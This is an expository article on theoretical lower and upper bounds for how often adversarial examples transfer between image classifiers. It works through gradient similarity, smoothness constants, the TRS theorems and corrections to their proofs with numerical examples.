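# Bounds on adversarial transfer from gradient similarity and model smoothness

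## What do the bounds try to measure?

An adversarial example is an input, usually an image, altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier misclassify it. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image built to fool one classifier also fools another, perhaps one with a different architecture or training data. This is a security problem because an attacker who cannot look inside a deployed system can train a substitute, attack the substitute, and send the result to the real system.

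Most knowledge about transfer comes from experiments. A smaller body of work tries to prove lower and upper limits on how often transfer happens, based on properties of the two classifiers: how closely their gradients align, how large those gradients are, and how quickly they change as the input changes. The central results are two theorems in *TRS* (Yang et al., 2021), a paper on training groups of classifiers that do not share weaknesses.

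### Losses, gradients and attacks

An image classifier F gives every possible label for an image x a confidence score. The scores add up to 1, and F predicts the label with the highest score. A loss function ℓ_F(x, y) turns the score of a label y into a penalty. Under the common cross-entropy loss, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the score, so scores of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 give losses of 0.105, 0.693 and 2.303. The predicted label therefore has the smallest loss. Some attacks depend on the loss being defined for every label, including the wrong ones.

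Training lowers a network's loss by changing its weights, whereas an attacker keeps the weights fixed and changes the image. To do this, the attacker uses the input gradient ∇ℓ_F(x, y), the vector of derivatives of the loss with respect to each pixel. For MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits, this vector has 784 entries. It points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and its length is the rate of increase in that direction.

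The attacker adds a perturbation δ to x whose size is at most ε, the perturbation radius. The theorems use the Euclidean norm for size, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. Experiments more often limit the largest change to any single pixel, which allows a much larger Euclidean norm for the same ε. For example, Yang and colleagues test transfer on MNIST with a limit of 0.3 per pixel, and changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives a Euclidean norm of 0.3 × √784 = 8.4.

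In an untargeted attack, the attacker looks for the δ that maximizes the loss for the true label y. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class y_t, the target label, and looks for the δ that minimizes the loss for y_t. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) describes single-step versions of both, which move every pixel by ε, either in the direction of the sign of the loss gradient for y or against the sign of the loss gradient for y_t. Iterated versions take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each.

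Attacks sometimes fail even on the model whose gradient the attacker used. Yang and colleagues call an attack (α, F)-effective if it succeeds against F with probability at least 1 − α, so α limits the attack's failure rate. Kurakin and colleagues report that a network misclassified about 63 to 69% of ImageNet photographs after a one-step untargeted attack, and more than 99% after an iterated attack aimed at the label with the lowest score. If any misclassification counts as success, α is roughly a third for the one-step attack and below 0.01 for the iterated one.

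### The event that the theorems count

Transfer involves two models. The source model F is the one on which the attacker computes δ; many papers call it the surrogate. The target model G is the one that the attacker hopes to fool with the same δ. (The target model has nothing to do with the target label y_t, which is a class.)

Yang and colleagues define transfer one image at a time. An untargeted attack transfers at x if

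F(x) = G(x) = y, and F(x + δ) ≠ y, and G(x + δ) ≠ y.

The transfer probability is the chance that, for a random image from the data, models F and G both classify the clean image correctly and the same perturbed version fools both. In an untargeted attack the models may make different mistakes, so a cat that F labels a dog and G labels a truck still counts. In a targeted attack both models must output the target label, F(x + δ) = G(x + δ) = y_t. *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2023) later reworked the lower bound but kept this definition of transfer.

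Each condition removes images from the count, but the denominator still includes all images, so the transfer probability cannot exceed either model's accuracy or the attack's success rate on F. If an attack fools F on 30% of images, the transfer probability is at most 30%, even if G misclassifies every one of them.

Many experimenters instead measure how many of the examples that fooled F also fool G. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran (2024), in *LOTOS*, define this conditional transfer rate as the probability that G misclassifies the perturbed image, given that both models classified the clean image correctly and F misclassifies the perturbed one. They object to the joint probability of Yang and colleagues because it also depends on the models' accuracy and the strength of the attack against F, which makes comparisons between settings unreliable. *Toward Reliable Machine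 Unlearning* (2025) repeats both the definition and the objection. Earlier, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied the same conditions in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, and *Transferable Perturbations of Deep Feature Distributions* (2020) used a targeted version, the share of targeted successes on the source model that are also targeted successes on the target model.

The choice matters because the two quantities can move in opposite directions. The invented counts below illustrate this for two attacks on the same pair of models, F and G, over 1,000 images. In this example, F and G misclassify the same 100 clean images.

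| | One-step attack | Iterated attack |
|---|---|---|
| Clean images that both models classify correctly | 900 | 900 |
| Of those 900: F wrong after the attack | 300 | 890 |
| Of those 900: F and G both wrong after the attack | 240 | 356 |
| Of those 900: only G wrong after the attack | 30 | 4 |
| Transfer probability | 240/1,000 = 24.0% | 356/1,000 = 35.6% |
| Conditional transfer rate | 240/300 = 80.0% | 356/890 = 40.0% |
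| Success rate among images that G had right | 270/900 = 30.0% | 360/900 = 40.0% |

Switching to the iterated attack raises the transfer probability by almost 50% but halves the conditional rate. Kurakin and colleagues found a similar pattern on ImageNet. Their iterated attacks were much stronger against the source model but somewhat less transferable, and they recommended one-step attacks against models that the attacker cannot inspect.

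In the table, the transfer probability equals the conditional transfer rate times the share of images that both models classify correctly and that F misclassifies after the attack (0.30 for the one-step attack, 0.89 for the iterated one). A change to the models can raise one of these factors while lowering the other. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues limited how strongly each layer of several ResNet-18 image networks could stretch its input, individual models became harder to fool, but the conditional transfer rate between them rose. These two results alone don't determine whether the transfer probability went up or down.

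Other papers use different denominators. The last row of the table follows *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026), which counts all examples that the target classified correctly before the attack, whether or not the attack succeeded on the source. *Is Robustness the Cost of Accuracy?* (2018) divides by all adversarial examples generated, including those that failed on the source. The "fooling rate" in *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) is the percentage of images that the target misclassifies. Yang and colleagues plot "attack success rates" between pairs of models, so readers cannot directly compare their figures with their theorems.

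### A floor for the attacker, a ceiling for the defender

An experiment measures transfer only for the attacks and models tested. An attacker who gets one attempt at a deployed system would like a lower bound on the transfer probability before making it. A defender would like an upper bound that also covers attacks nobody has tried yet. Either bound can turn out to be vacuous. A lower bound of zero or less, or an upper bound of one or more, is true of every pair of models.

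Bounding the joint event helps the attacker more than the defender. On the same images and the same untargeted perturbations, the transfer probability is never larger than the conditional rate, the success rate among images that G originally classified correctly, or G's overall error after the attack, because each of these has a numerator at least as large and a denominator no larger. A lower bound on the transfer probability is therefore a lower bound on all three, but an upper bound may not hold for any of them. In the one-step column of the table, an upper bound of 25% would be correct even though 80% of the examples that fool F also fool G. An attacker who tests examples on F and sends only those that fool it would get the 80% rate.

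A defender can convert a ceiling on the transfer probability into one on the conditional rate by dividing it by the share of images that both models classify correctly when clean and that F misclassifies after the attack. If the models have error rates η_F and η_G on clean images, this share is at least 1 − α − η_F − η_G. With error rates of 5% each and α = 0.1, the share is at least 0.8, so a 20% ceiling on the transfer probability becomes a 25% ceiling on the conditional rate. With α = 0.7, the guaranteed share drops to 0.2 and the ceiling on the conditional rate rises to 100%. The difference between the two measures is modest for accurate models and strong attacks, but grows large when the attack on the source is weak.

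No theory before 2021 had reached a bound of this kind. Tramèr and colleagues found that two networks trained on MNIST shared, on average, about 25 mutually perpendicular adversarial directions per image. They also proved conditions under which one simple perturbation can fool a model, but guaranteed only that the probability is above zero. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, defined transferability as the target model's loss on the perturbed input and showed that, to first order, it depends on the length of the target's gradient and the angle between that gradient and the source's. Yang and colleagues bounded the probability of transfer itself, using three properties of the models.

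### Direction, length and rate of change

Gradient similarity S is the cosine of the angle between the two input gradients at one input and label:

S(x, y) = ∇ℓ_F(x, y) · ∇ℓ_G(x, y) / (‖∇ℓ_F(x, y)‖ ‖∇ℓ_G(x, y)‖).

The cosine similarity S is 1 when the gradients point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths. With one-pixel images, the gradients are single slopes, so S can only be 1 or −1. Slopes of 3 and 0.2 give S = 1, while slopes of 3 and −0.2 give S = −1. Values in between need at least two pixels. The gradients (1, 0) and (3, 4) have S = 0.6. If either gradient is zero, S is undefined. Two random directions in the 784 dimensions of MNIST have a cosine of typical size 1/28, or about 0.036, so a value of 0.2 is much larger than expected by chance.

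The theorems use S_low, the infimum of S over all inputs and all labels, and S_high, the supremum, rather than S at a typical image. The labels include wrong ones, such as "truck" for a photograph of a cat. A single input with opposed gradients makes S_low −1, however well the gradients agree elsewhere. Zhang and colleagues distinguish the infimum from the expected similarity over the data. Of the two, only the expected similarity can be estimated from a sample of images.

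The gradient bound B is the largest length that either model's input gradient reaches anywhere. Moving the input by a distance r changes the loss by at most B·r, so B is a Lipschitz constant of the loss. For a one-pixel image with the loss ℓ(x) = 3x on the interval from 0 to 1, B is 3, and a perturbation of 0.1 changes the loss by at most 0.3.

The smoothness constant β is a Lipschitz constant of the gradient, which means that moving the input by r changes the gradient vector by at most β·r. The straight line ℓ(x) = 3x has the same slope everywhere, so β = 0. The small ripple ℓ(x) = 0.01 (1 + sin 100x) has slope cos 100x, which never exceeds 1 in size, so B = 1. That slope changes at a rate of up to 100, so β = 100. The ripple therefore has a smaller B than the line but a much larger β. Its slope reverses sign about every 0.03 units, so you can't infer the gradient 0.1 away from the gradient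 at x. The theorems need β because they use gradients at the clean image to draw a conclusion about the perturbed one. A loss with a sharp corner has no finite β, even when its slope is bounded, as with ℓ(x) = |x|, where B = 1.

The constants B and β both depend on the units of the input. Kurakin and colleagues state ε on a pixel scale from 0 to 255. Rescaling images from the range 0 to 1 onto that scale divides B by 255 and β by 255² but doesn't change the gradient similarity.

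Papers on transfer use the word "smoothness" for both properties. Yang and colleagues formally define it by β, with a smaller β meaning a smoother model. Zhang and colleagues use a similar but local measure, the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, averaged over the data. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the most curved direction. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues write of smoothness "via Lipschitzness", by which they mean the property measured by B. Demontis and colleagues also use the word in this sense when they describe strongly regularised classifiers, which have small input gradients, as learning smoother functions.

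*TRS* uses both senses of smoothness. Its theorems assume a small β, but its training method adds a "model smoothness loss" that penalises the largest gradient length in a small neighbourhood of each training image, which is a local version of B. Yang and colleagues argue that β is hard to penalise directly, that limiting gradient length also limits β for common neural networks, and that the penalty shrinks the weights, which reduces how fast the gradient can change. Limiting gradient length may also limit β in the networks they train, but it does not do so for functions in general. Making the ripple ten times lower and ten times faster leaves B at 1 but raises β from 100 to 1,000.

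## How does a perturbation made on one model act on another?

A linear approximation based on the gradients at the clean image estimates how much a perturbation raises G's loss. It would be exact if G's loss had the same slope everywhere (β = 0), but real losses curve, so the calculation also needs a bound on the error from curvature. For a single image x with true label y, let g_F and g_G be the two models' input gradients at x, and let θ be the angle between them, so that cos θ is the gradient similarity S(x, y).

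### A step along the source model's gradient

A short perturbation δ raises G's loss by about δ · g_G, the dot product of the perturbation with G's gradient. An attacker who has only F picks the δ that does the most damage to F. Under a Euclidean limit ε, that is a step of length ε along F's gradient, δ = ε g_F/‖g_F‖. Demontis and colleagues put this step into G's loss and get

rise in G's loss ≈ ε (g_F · g_G)/‖g_F‖ = ε ‖g_G‖ cos θ.

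An attacker with access to G would step along g_G instead and gain ε‖g_G‖. The step computed on F therefore achieves a fraction cos θ of that gain.

Suppose an image has two pixels, with g_F = (7, 0) and g_G = (1.2, 1.6). G's gradient has length 2, and the cosine between the two gradients is 0.6. With ε = 0.5, the step along F's gradient is (0.5, 0), which raises G's loss by 0.5 × 1.2 = 0.6. The step along G's own gradient is (0.3, 0.4), which raises it by 0.36 + 0.64 = 1.0. The length of F's gradient, 7, doesn't affect these results because the attacker uses only the gradient's direction.

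The length of G's gradient does affect the rise, so a high cosine alone does not guarantee a large one. With ε = 0.5, a cosine of 0.9 and a gradient of length 0.1 give a rise of 0.045, while a cosine of 0.2 and a gradient of length 3 give 0.3. Researchers usually report the mean cosine over a set of images. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) does so with the caution that a cosine over all pixels also counts the many pixels that robustly trained models largely ignore. The mean cosine can also mislead because the rise on each image depends on that image's gradient length. Suppose one image has a gradient of length 2 and a cosine of 0.1, and another has length 0.2 and a cosine of 0.9. Multiplying the mean cosine of 0.5 by the mean length of 1.1 gives a rise of 0.55ε, but the actual mean rise is 0.19ε.

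The cosine is also specific to the Euclidean norm. Under a per-pixel limit, the best first-order step is the sign step, and the fraction achieved on G is no longer cos θ and can have the opposite sign from it. For g_F = (3, 1) and g_G = (1, −2), the cosine is 0.14, so a small Euclidean step along F's gradient raises G's loss slightly. The sign step (ε, ε) lowers G's loss by ε to first order.

In this formula, a transferred attack can never beat a direct one, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. But Demontis and colleagues found that some transferred attacks that tamper with training data did beat direct ones, and they cite similar findings for perturbed inputs. They attribute this to smoother source models, which can lead the attacker to a better maximum of the target's loss than the target's own irregular gradient does. A straight-line approximation cannot capture this effect because it ignores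 how the gradient changes along the perturbation.

### The error from curvature

The smoothness constant β limits that change. Consider the straight path from x to x + δ, where δ has length ε. At a fraction t of the way, the point is tε from x, so G's gradient there differs from g_G by at most βtε. The rate at which the loss changes with t therefore differs from δ · g_G by at most ε × βtε = βε²t. Adding this up from t = 0 to t = 1 gives βε²/2, so

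|ℓ_G(x + δ, y) − ℓ_G(x, y) − δ · g_G| ≤ βε²/2.

*TRS* derives the same limit from Taylor's theorem. The limit is correct, but the paper's appendix misprints the quadratic term, applying the matrix of second derivatives to a shortened copy of δ instead of evaluating that matrix at a point partway along δ. Knowing β alone does not give a tighter limit, because G's loss could be a parabola that curves upwards or downwards at rate β along the whole path.

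For a step of length ε along F's gradient, the rise in G's loss lies between ε‖g_G‖ cos θ − βε²/2 and ε‖g_G‖ cos θ + βε²/2. Doubling ε doubles the first-order estimate of the rise, ε‖g_G‖ cos θ, but quadruples the uncertainty around it.

### How much rise is enough?

Whether G errs depends on its loss on the clean input. With two classes and cross-entropy loss, G is wrong when it gives the true label a score below one half, so that its loss exceeds ln 2 = 0.693. *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018) uses this threshold to study the smallest perturbation that fools a single model. If G gives the true label a score of 0.705, its clean loss is 0.35, and it errs once the loss rises by more than 0.343.

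Call this required rise τ. For a perturbation of length ε,

G errs at x + δ if δ · g_G − βε²/2 > τ,

G does not err at x + δ if δ · g_G + βε²/2 < τ.

When both models classify x correctly and δ fools F, the upper condition guarantees transfer at x and the lower one rules it out. If neither condition holds, the gradients at x do not determine whether δ transfers. The table applies these conditions with τ = 0.343, ‖g_G‖ = 2, ε = 0.5 and β = 0.8, so the first-order rise equals cos θ and the uncertainty is ±0.1.

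| cos θ | Rise in G's loss | G's score for the true label afterwards | Is G fooled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.1 to 0.1 | 0.78 to 0.64 | No |
| 0.2 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0.64 to 0.52 | No |
| 0.3 | 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.58 to 0.47 | Undecided |
| 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.47 to 0.39 | Yes |
| 1 | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.29 to 0.23 | Yes |

When the cosine is between 0.243 and 0.443, the bounds do not determine whether the perturbation transfers. The width of this range is βε/‖g_G‖ = 0.2. A smoother target has a smaller β, which narrows the range from both sides. This makes the outcome easier to predict but does not necessarily make transfer less likely.

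The guaranteed increase in G's loss, ε‖g_G‖ cos θ − βε²/2, grows with step length only up to ε = ‖g_G‖ cos θ/β. It then declines, because a longer step leaves more room for the loss to bend back down. Its maximum is (‖g_G‖ cos θ)²/(2β). For cos θ = 0.3 the maximum is 0.225, which is too small to guarantee that a step of any length along F's gradient will fool this G. A guarantee requires a cosine of at least 0.37. At cos θ = 0.5, any step with a length between 0.42 and 2.08 is guaranteed to fool G.

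Defenders can use the same inequality to calculate a safe distance. *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness* (2019) combines a model's local gradient with a limit on the first-order error to find the smallest perturbation that could fool it. This corresponds to cos θ = 1, so in the example no perturbation shorter than 0.166 can fool G. If the attacker steps along F's gradient and the cosine is 0.3, the safe distance grows to 0.44.

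With more than two classes, the undecided range is wider, because G can keep the right label with a score below one half if no other label scores higher. A loss above ln 2 is therefore still necessary for an error but no longer sufficient. With C classes, a loss above ln C is sufficient, because a score below 1/C cannot be the highest. For ten classes that threshold is 2.303. G's loss starts at 0.35 in the example, so it would have to rise by 1.953, but no perturbation of length 0.5 can raise it by more than 1.1. In this example, the true label's loss alone can rule out transfer but cannot guarantee it. A sharper test would have to compare the true label's loss with that of its closest rival at the perturbed image, which requires the gradients for both labels.

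In a targeted attack, G's loss for the target label y_t falls by ε‖g_G‖ cos θ, to within βε²/2, where g_G and θ are now computed using y_t instead of y. The ln 2 threshold now guarantees success for any number of classes, because a loss below 0.693 for y_t means that y_t has more than half of the total score, so G must output it.

### Perturbations that leave the source gradient

Few real attacks take a single Euclidean step along g_F. Sign steps move in a different direction, clipping pixels to their valid range changes the perturbation, and iterated attacks recompute the gradient at each step. The two conditions above still apply because they hold for any δ, but δ · g_G no longer equals ε‖g_G‖ cos θ.

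A short calculation gives its range. Let u and v be the unit vectors along g_F and g_G. Split the perturbation into a part along u, of size c, and a remainder w perpendicular to u. If δ has length ε, then w has length √(ε² − c²). G's direction splits in the same way, into cos θ along u and sin θ along some unit vector n perpendicular to u. The component of δ along G's gradient is therefore

δ · v = c cos θ + (w · n) sin θ.

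The product w · n can take any value from −√(ε² − c²) to √(ε² − c²), depending on which way the remainder points. So

c cos θ − √(ε² − c²) sin θ ≤ δ · v ≤ c cos θ + √(ε² − c²) sin θ.

Both ends of the range are attainable. They are ε cos(θ + φ) and ε cos(θ − φ), where φ is the angle between the perturbation and F's gradient. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derived the same inequality for searching databases of vectors and showed that it is tight.

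For a pure gradient step, c = ε and the range shrinks to the single value ε cos θ. The range widens quickly as the perturbation turns away from F's gradient. With cos θ = 0.5, ε = 0.5 and c = 0.4, the perturbation's component along F's gradient is 80% of its length, but its component along G's gradient can be anything from −0.06 to 0.46. With ‖g_G‖ = 2, the first-order change in G's loss ranges from −0.12 to 0.92, compared with 0.5 for the pure gradient step. All these perturbations have the same first-order effect on F, so an attacker who can see only F's gradient cannot choose between them. The first-order change in G's loss is sure to be positive only when c/ε exceeds sin θ, which is 0.87 here.

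These are worst and best cases. If the remainder w pointed in a random direction among the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, it would typically contribute about 0.3 × 0.87/28 = 0.009 to δ · v, and the component would stay close to 0.2. But two networks trained on similar data may respond to similar patterns, so the part of δ that does not follow F's gradient may not be random relative to G's gradient.

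Smoothness of the source model limits how far an iterated attack can turn from g_F. If F also has a gradient of length 2 and β = 0.8, its gradient within 0.5 of x differs from g_F by at most 0.4, so it turns by at most arcsin(0.4/2) = 11.5°. An attack that keeps stepping along the current gradient, with only a Euclidean limit on its total movement, ends within that angle of g_F. Allowing for this turn and for curvature, the rise in G's loss at cos θ = 0.5 lies between 0.22 and 0.76, so the guarantee from the table no longer holds.

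The proof of the lower bound in *TRS* also allows for perturbations that stray from F's gradient, but its inequality is looser. It uses the straight-line distance between the unit vectors, ‖u − v‖ = √(2 − 2 cos θ), to show that a perturbation with component c along one gradient has a component of at least c − ε√(2 − 2 cos θ) along the other. For a pure gradient step with ε = 0.5, this gives 0 at cos θ = 0.5, where the exact component is 0.25, and 0.28 at cos θ = 0.9, where the exact component is 0.45. The two formulas agree only when c = ε sin(θ/2), which at cos θ = 0.5 means that the perturbation's component along F's gradient is half its length. For perturbations that follow F's gradient closely, as those from a gradient attack on a smooth model do, the *TRS* bound is well below what the angle guarantees.

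### Why perpendicular gradients do not rule out transfer

When cos θ = 0, a step along F's gradient has no first-order effect on G's loss. Curvature can still change that loss by up to βε²/2, or 0.1 in the example, which is too little to fool G. At ε = 0.5, this limit reaches the required 0.343 when β is about 2.74. For β at or above that value, perpendicular gradients at x no longer rule out fooling G, even with a pure gradient step.

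*TRS* illustrates this with two decision boundaries that lie close together but are perpendicular almost everywhere. Two zigzag lines can have this property. If one slopes up at 45° wherever the other slopes down at 45°, their normals are perpendicular everywhere except at the corners. Yet the lines follow the same overall course and are never farther apart than the height of one zigzag, so a perturbation that extends past the zigzags crosses both. The gradient of a loss with such a boundary turns by 90° at each corner, so the loss has a very large β.

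A single perturbation can fool two smooth models even when their gradients are perpendicular. The direction halfway between u and v makes an angle of 45° with each, so a perturbation of length ε along it has a component of ε/√2 along each gradient, or about 71% of the maximum. In the example, with both gradients of length 2, both losses rise by at least 0.5 × 2 × 0.71 − 0.1 = 0.61. If F needs the same rise of 0.343 as G, this perturbation fools both.

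For any angle θ between the gradients, *TRS* proves that the smaller of the perturbation's components along them is at most ε√((1 + cos θ)/2), and the direction halfway between them attains this. This maximum falls slowly as the angle grows, from 0.87ε at a cosine of 0.5 to 0.71ε at 0 and 0.5ε at −0.5. In the example, a perturbation can raise both losses by at least 0.4 even when the gradients are 120° apart. The bound rules out every shared perturbation of length 0.5 only when the cosine is below about −0.88. The smallest perturbation that could fool both models grows from 0.166 when the gradients are parallel to 0.228 when they are perpendicular, an increase of slightly less than a factor of √2.

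A lemma by Tramèr and colleagues explains why blocking one direction achieves little. If a perturbation needs at least a share a of its length along a gradient to succeed, then up to 1/a² mutually perpendicular perturbations can have that share, if the input has enough dimensions. (Their formula for applying the lemma inverts this share, which should be the required rise divided by the product of ε and the gradient's length.) In the example, a perturbation with a share just above 0.443 is certain to fool G. Since 1/0.443² ≈ 5.1, there can be five mutually perpendicular directions that all work. F's gradient can be perpendicular to G's while many other directions still raise both losses.

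An attacker can compute the halfway direction only with access to both models, as in attacks on several models at once. Perpendicular gradients protect a smooth target against the pure gradient step and against steps whose remaining part is mostly unrelated to G. But a perturbation can have a component along G's gradient even if the attacker does not know that gradient, so an upper bound that covers every perturbation able to fool F must allow for the halfway direction.

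An experiment in *Stochastic Combinatorial Ensembles for Defending Against Adversarial Examples* (2018) is consistent with this partial protection. It trained pairs of small networks on MNIST so that the derivatives of their outputs with respect to the input would be parallel or perpendicular. The median success rate of transferred attacks was about 92% for the parallel pairs and 17% for the perpendicular ones. The attacks that still transferred between perpendicular pairs could be due to curvature, perturbations that strayed towards the other model's gradient, or training that did not make the derivatives fully perpendicular. The success rates alone are not enough to distinguish these causes.

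## When is an attack guaranteed to transfer?

The conditions above apply to one image and one perturbation at a time. *TRS* uses them to derive a lower bound on the transfer probability, for targeted attacks in the main text and for untargeted attacks in an appendix. The bound depends on the two models' error rates on clean images (η_F and η_G), the attack failure rate α, the perturbation radius ε, the smoothness constant β and the lowest gradient similarity S_low.

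### The theorem and its constants

Let u and v be the unit vectors along F's and G's input gradients at the clean image, this time computed for the target label y_t. A targeted attack tries to lower the loss for y_t, so a good perturbation points against the gradients, and its components δ · u and δ · v are negative. Both always lie between −ε and ε. If both models are β-smooth and the attack makes F output y_t with probability at least 1 − α, the theorem states that

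Pr(transfer) ≥ (1 − α) − (η_F + η_G) − [ε(1 + α) + c_F(1 − α)]/(c_G + ε) − [ε(1 − α)/(c_G + ε)] √(2 − 2S_low).

The constants c_F and c_G connect the components of the perturbation to the models' predictions:

c_F = max over x of [min over y of ℓ_F(x + δ, y) − ℓ_F(x, y_t) + βε²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_F(x, y_t)‖,

c_G = min over x of [min over y of ℓ_G(x + δ, y) − ℓ_G(x, y_t) − βε²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_G(x, y_t)‖.

The constant c_F is the largest value, over all inputs, of a ratio. Its numerator is the lowest loss F gives to any label on the perturbed image, minus F's loss for y_t on the clean image, plus βε²/2 to allow for curvature. Its denominator is the length of F's gradient. The constant c_G is the smallest value of the same ratio for G, with βε²/2 subtracted instead of added.

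If δ · u is above c_F, F cannot output the target label y_t. If δ · v is at or below c_G, G must output y_t. For example, if c_G were −0.2ε, any perturbation with a component of at least 0.2ε against G's gradient would make G output y_t, whatever the image.

### The proof

Transfer fails if F misclassifies the clean image, G misclassifies it, F does not output y_t on the perturbed image, or G does not. The probability that at least one of these happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

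Pr(transfer) ≥ 1 − η_F − η_G − α − Pr(G does not output y_t).

The rest of the proof limits the last term, using what the attack's success on F implies about G.

A Taylor expansion links predictions to gradients. It shows that F's loss for y_t on the perturbed image is at least its loss on the clean image plus δ · ∇ℓ_F(x, y_t) − βε²/2. If this lower bound exceeds F's loss for some other label, F does not output y_t. This happens whenever δ · u > c_F. Since F fails to output y_t on at most a fraction α of images, Pr(δ · u > c_F) ≤ α. The same expansion with the opposite error term shows that G can fail to output y_t only if δ · v > c_G.

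The next step is the lemma from the previous section, by which the components of δ along u and v differ by at most ε√(2 − 2 cos θ). Replacing cos θ by S_low gives a limit that holds for every image. Define

t = c_F + ε√(2 − 2S_low).

If δ · v > t, then δ · u > c_F. The second inequality holds for at most a fraction α of images, so Pr(δ · v > t) ≤ α.

The proof now needs the probability that δ · v exceeds c_G instead of t. It gets this from the average of δ · v, which is at most αε + (1 − α)t, because no component exceeds ε and at most a share α exceeds t. Markov's inequality says that a quantity that is never negative exceeds a level a with probability at most its average divided by a. Since δ · v can be negative, the proof adds ε to it first, which gives

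Pr(δ · v > c_G) ≤ M, where M = [ε(1 + α) + t(1 − α)]/(ε + c_G).

Substituting M into the union bound gives the theorem, whose right-hand side is 1 − α − η_F − η_G − M. This step requires c_G > −ε, which the theorem's statement omits. Otherwise the denominator is zero or negative and Markov's inequality does not apply.

For an untargeted attack, the loss for the true label y has to rise, so the signs reverse. The constant c_F is now a minimum, with βε²/2 subtracted, and c_G is a maximum, with βε²/2 added. Both compare the clean loss for y with the lowest loss of any wrong label on the perturbed image, and both range over the images in the data instead of all possible inputs. The Markov term becomes

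[ε(1 + α) − (c_F − ε√(2 − 2S_low))(1 − α)]/(ε − c_G).

This equals the targeted term with the signs of c_F and c_G reversed, so a numerical example for one theorem also works for the other.

### Two errors in how the constants are defined

The targeted theorem, as printed, can never give a positive lower bound. The following calculation, which is not in the paper, shows why.

The minimum inside c_G runs over all labels, including y_t. When G outputs y_t on the perturbed image, the lowest loss is that of y_t, so c_G is computed from the same loss that the perturbation produced. Suppose G has two classes, its gradient has length 4, curvature is negligible, and the attack lowers G's loss for y_t from 2.0 to 0.3. Then δ · v is −1.7/4 = −0.425, and c_G is (0.3 − 2.0)/4, the same value. A perturbation can never do better than c_G requires, however strongly it fools G.

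In general, smoothness implies that

δ · v ≥ [ℓ_G(x + δ, y_t) − ℓ_G(x, y_t) − βε²/2] / ‖∇ℓ_G(x, y_t)‖ ≥ c_G

for every input. On any image where the attack succeeds on F, the same reasoning gives δ · u ≤ c_F and therefore δ · v ≤ t. Combining the two gives c_G ≤ t as soon as the attack succeeds once.

The numerator of M equals (1 − α)(ε + t) + 2αε. If t ≥ c_G, this is at least (1 − α)(ε + c_G) + α(ε + c_G) = ε + c_G, because c_G cannot exceed ε. So M is at least 1, and the lower bound on the transfer probability is at most −α − η_F − η_G.

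Leaving y_t out of the minimum in c_G fixes this, as the untargeted theorem does with y. The proof still works, because G fails to predict y_t only if some other label has a loss at least as low. In the example, the other label has a loss of 1.35 after the attack, so the requirement becomes (1.35 − 2.0)/4 = −0.16, which the perturbation easily meets.

The second error is that the maximum in c_F covers all inputs, including those that F already assigns to y_t with high confidence. Losses are never negative, so c_F is positive if F's loss for y_t is below βε²/2 on even one input. With ε = 0.5 and β = 0.8, that means a score above 0.905 for y_t. When c_F is positive, a successful perturbation is no longer guaranteed to point against F's gradient at all.

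The untargeted theorem has a related problem with clean images that F misclassifies. With two classes, c_F is negative if the attack does not lower the loss on even one such image, and c_G is positive if G correctly classifies even one image both before and after the attack. When both hold, the bound is vacuous for any gradient similarity.

Images that either model misclassifies cannot count as transfers, and the terms η_F and η_G already account for them. The maxima and minima therefore only need to cover images that both models classify correctly. For a targeted attack, they can also exclude images whose true label is y_t. The rest of this section uses the constants with both corrections.

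### Markov's inequality makes the bound weaker

Even with corrected constants, the last step of the proof is unnecessary. Before applying Markov's inequality, the proof has already shown that at most a share α of images have δ · v above t. If t ≤ c_G, at most a share α can have δ · v above c_G either. So G misses y_t with probability at most α, and the union bound gives

Pr(transfer) ≥ 1 − 2α − η_F − η_G.

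This is never weaker than the theorem, because M is always at least α. If t > c_G, the direct argument gives no guarantee, but neither does the theorem, because M is then at least 1.

Suppose the attack fails on 5% of images, each model misclassifies 5% of clean images, c_F = −0.9ε and c_G = −0.2ε. Successful perturbations then have a component of at least 0.9ε against F's gradient, and 0.2ε against G's gradient is enough to fool G. At S_low = 0.9, t = −0.9ε + 0.447ε = −0.453ε, well below c_G. At most 5% of images have a component above −0.453ε, and the direct argument uses this to obtain a lower bound of 0.80. The theorem instead uses only an upper limit of −0.38ε on the average component. That limit allows up to 77% of images to have a component above −0.2ε, so the bound drops to 0.075.

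| S_low | t | Theorem's lower bound | Direct argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | −0.90ε | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 0.9 | −0.45ε | 0.08 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | −0.27ε | −0.14 | 0.80 |
| 0.7 | −0.13ε | −0.31 | No guarantee |
| 0.5 | 0.10ε | −0.58 | No guarantee |
| 0.3 | 0.28ε | −0.80 | No guarantee |

The direct argument works for any S_low of at least 0.755, while the theorem's bound becomes positive only when S_low reaches about 0.87. Even with perfectly aligned gradients, the theorem guarantees only 0.61, compared with 0.80 from the direct argument.

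The bound of 0.80 is still too low, because it counts some failures twice. If G misses y_t on an image that both models classify correctly, then δ · v > c_G ≥ t, so δ · u > c_F and F misses y_t too. Every failure on G is therefore also a failure on F. Counting these failures once gives

Pr(transfer) ≥ 1 − α − η_F − η_G = 0.85.

When t ≤ c_G, every perturbation that fools F on a correctly classified image also fools G, so the conditional transfer rate is 100%. The theorem gives no guarantee when t > c_G. The decline from 0.61 to 0.08 in the table comes entirely from Markov's inequality, not from a gradual decline in transfer.

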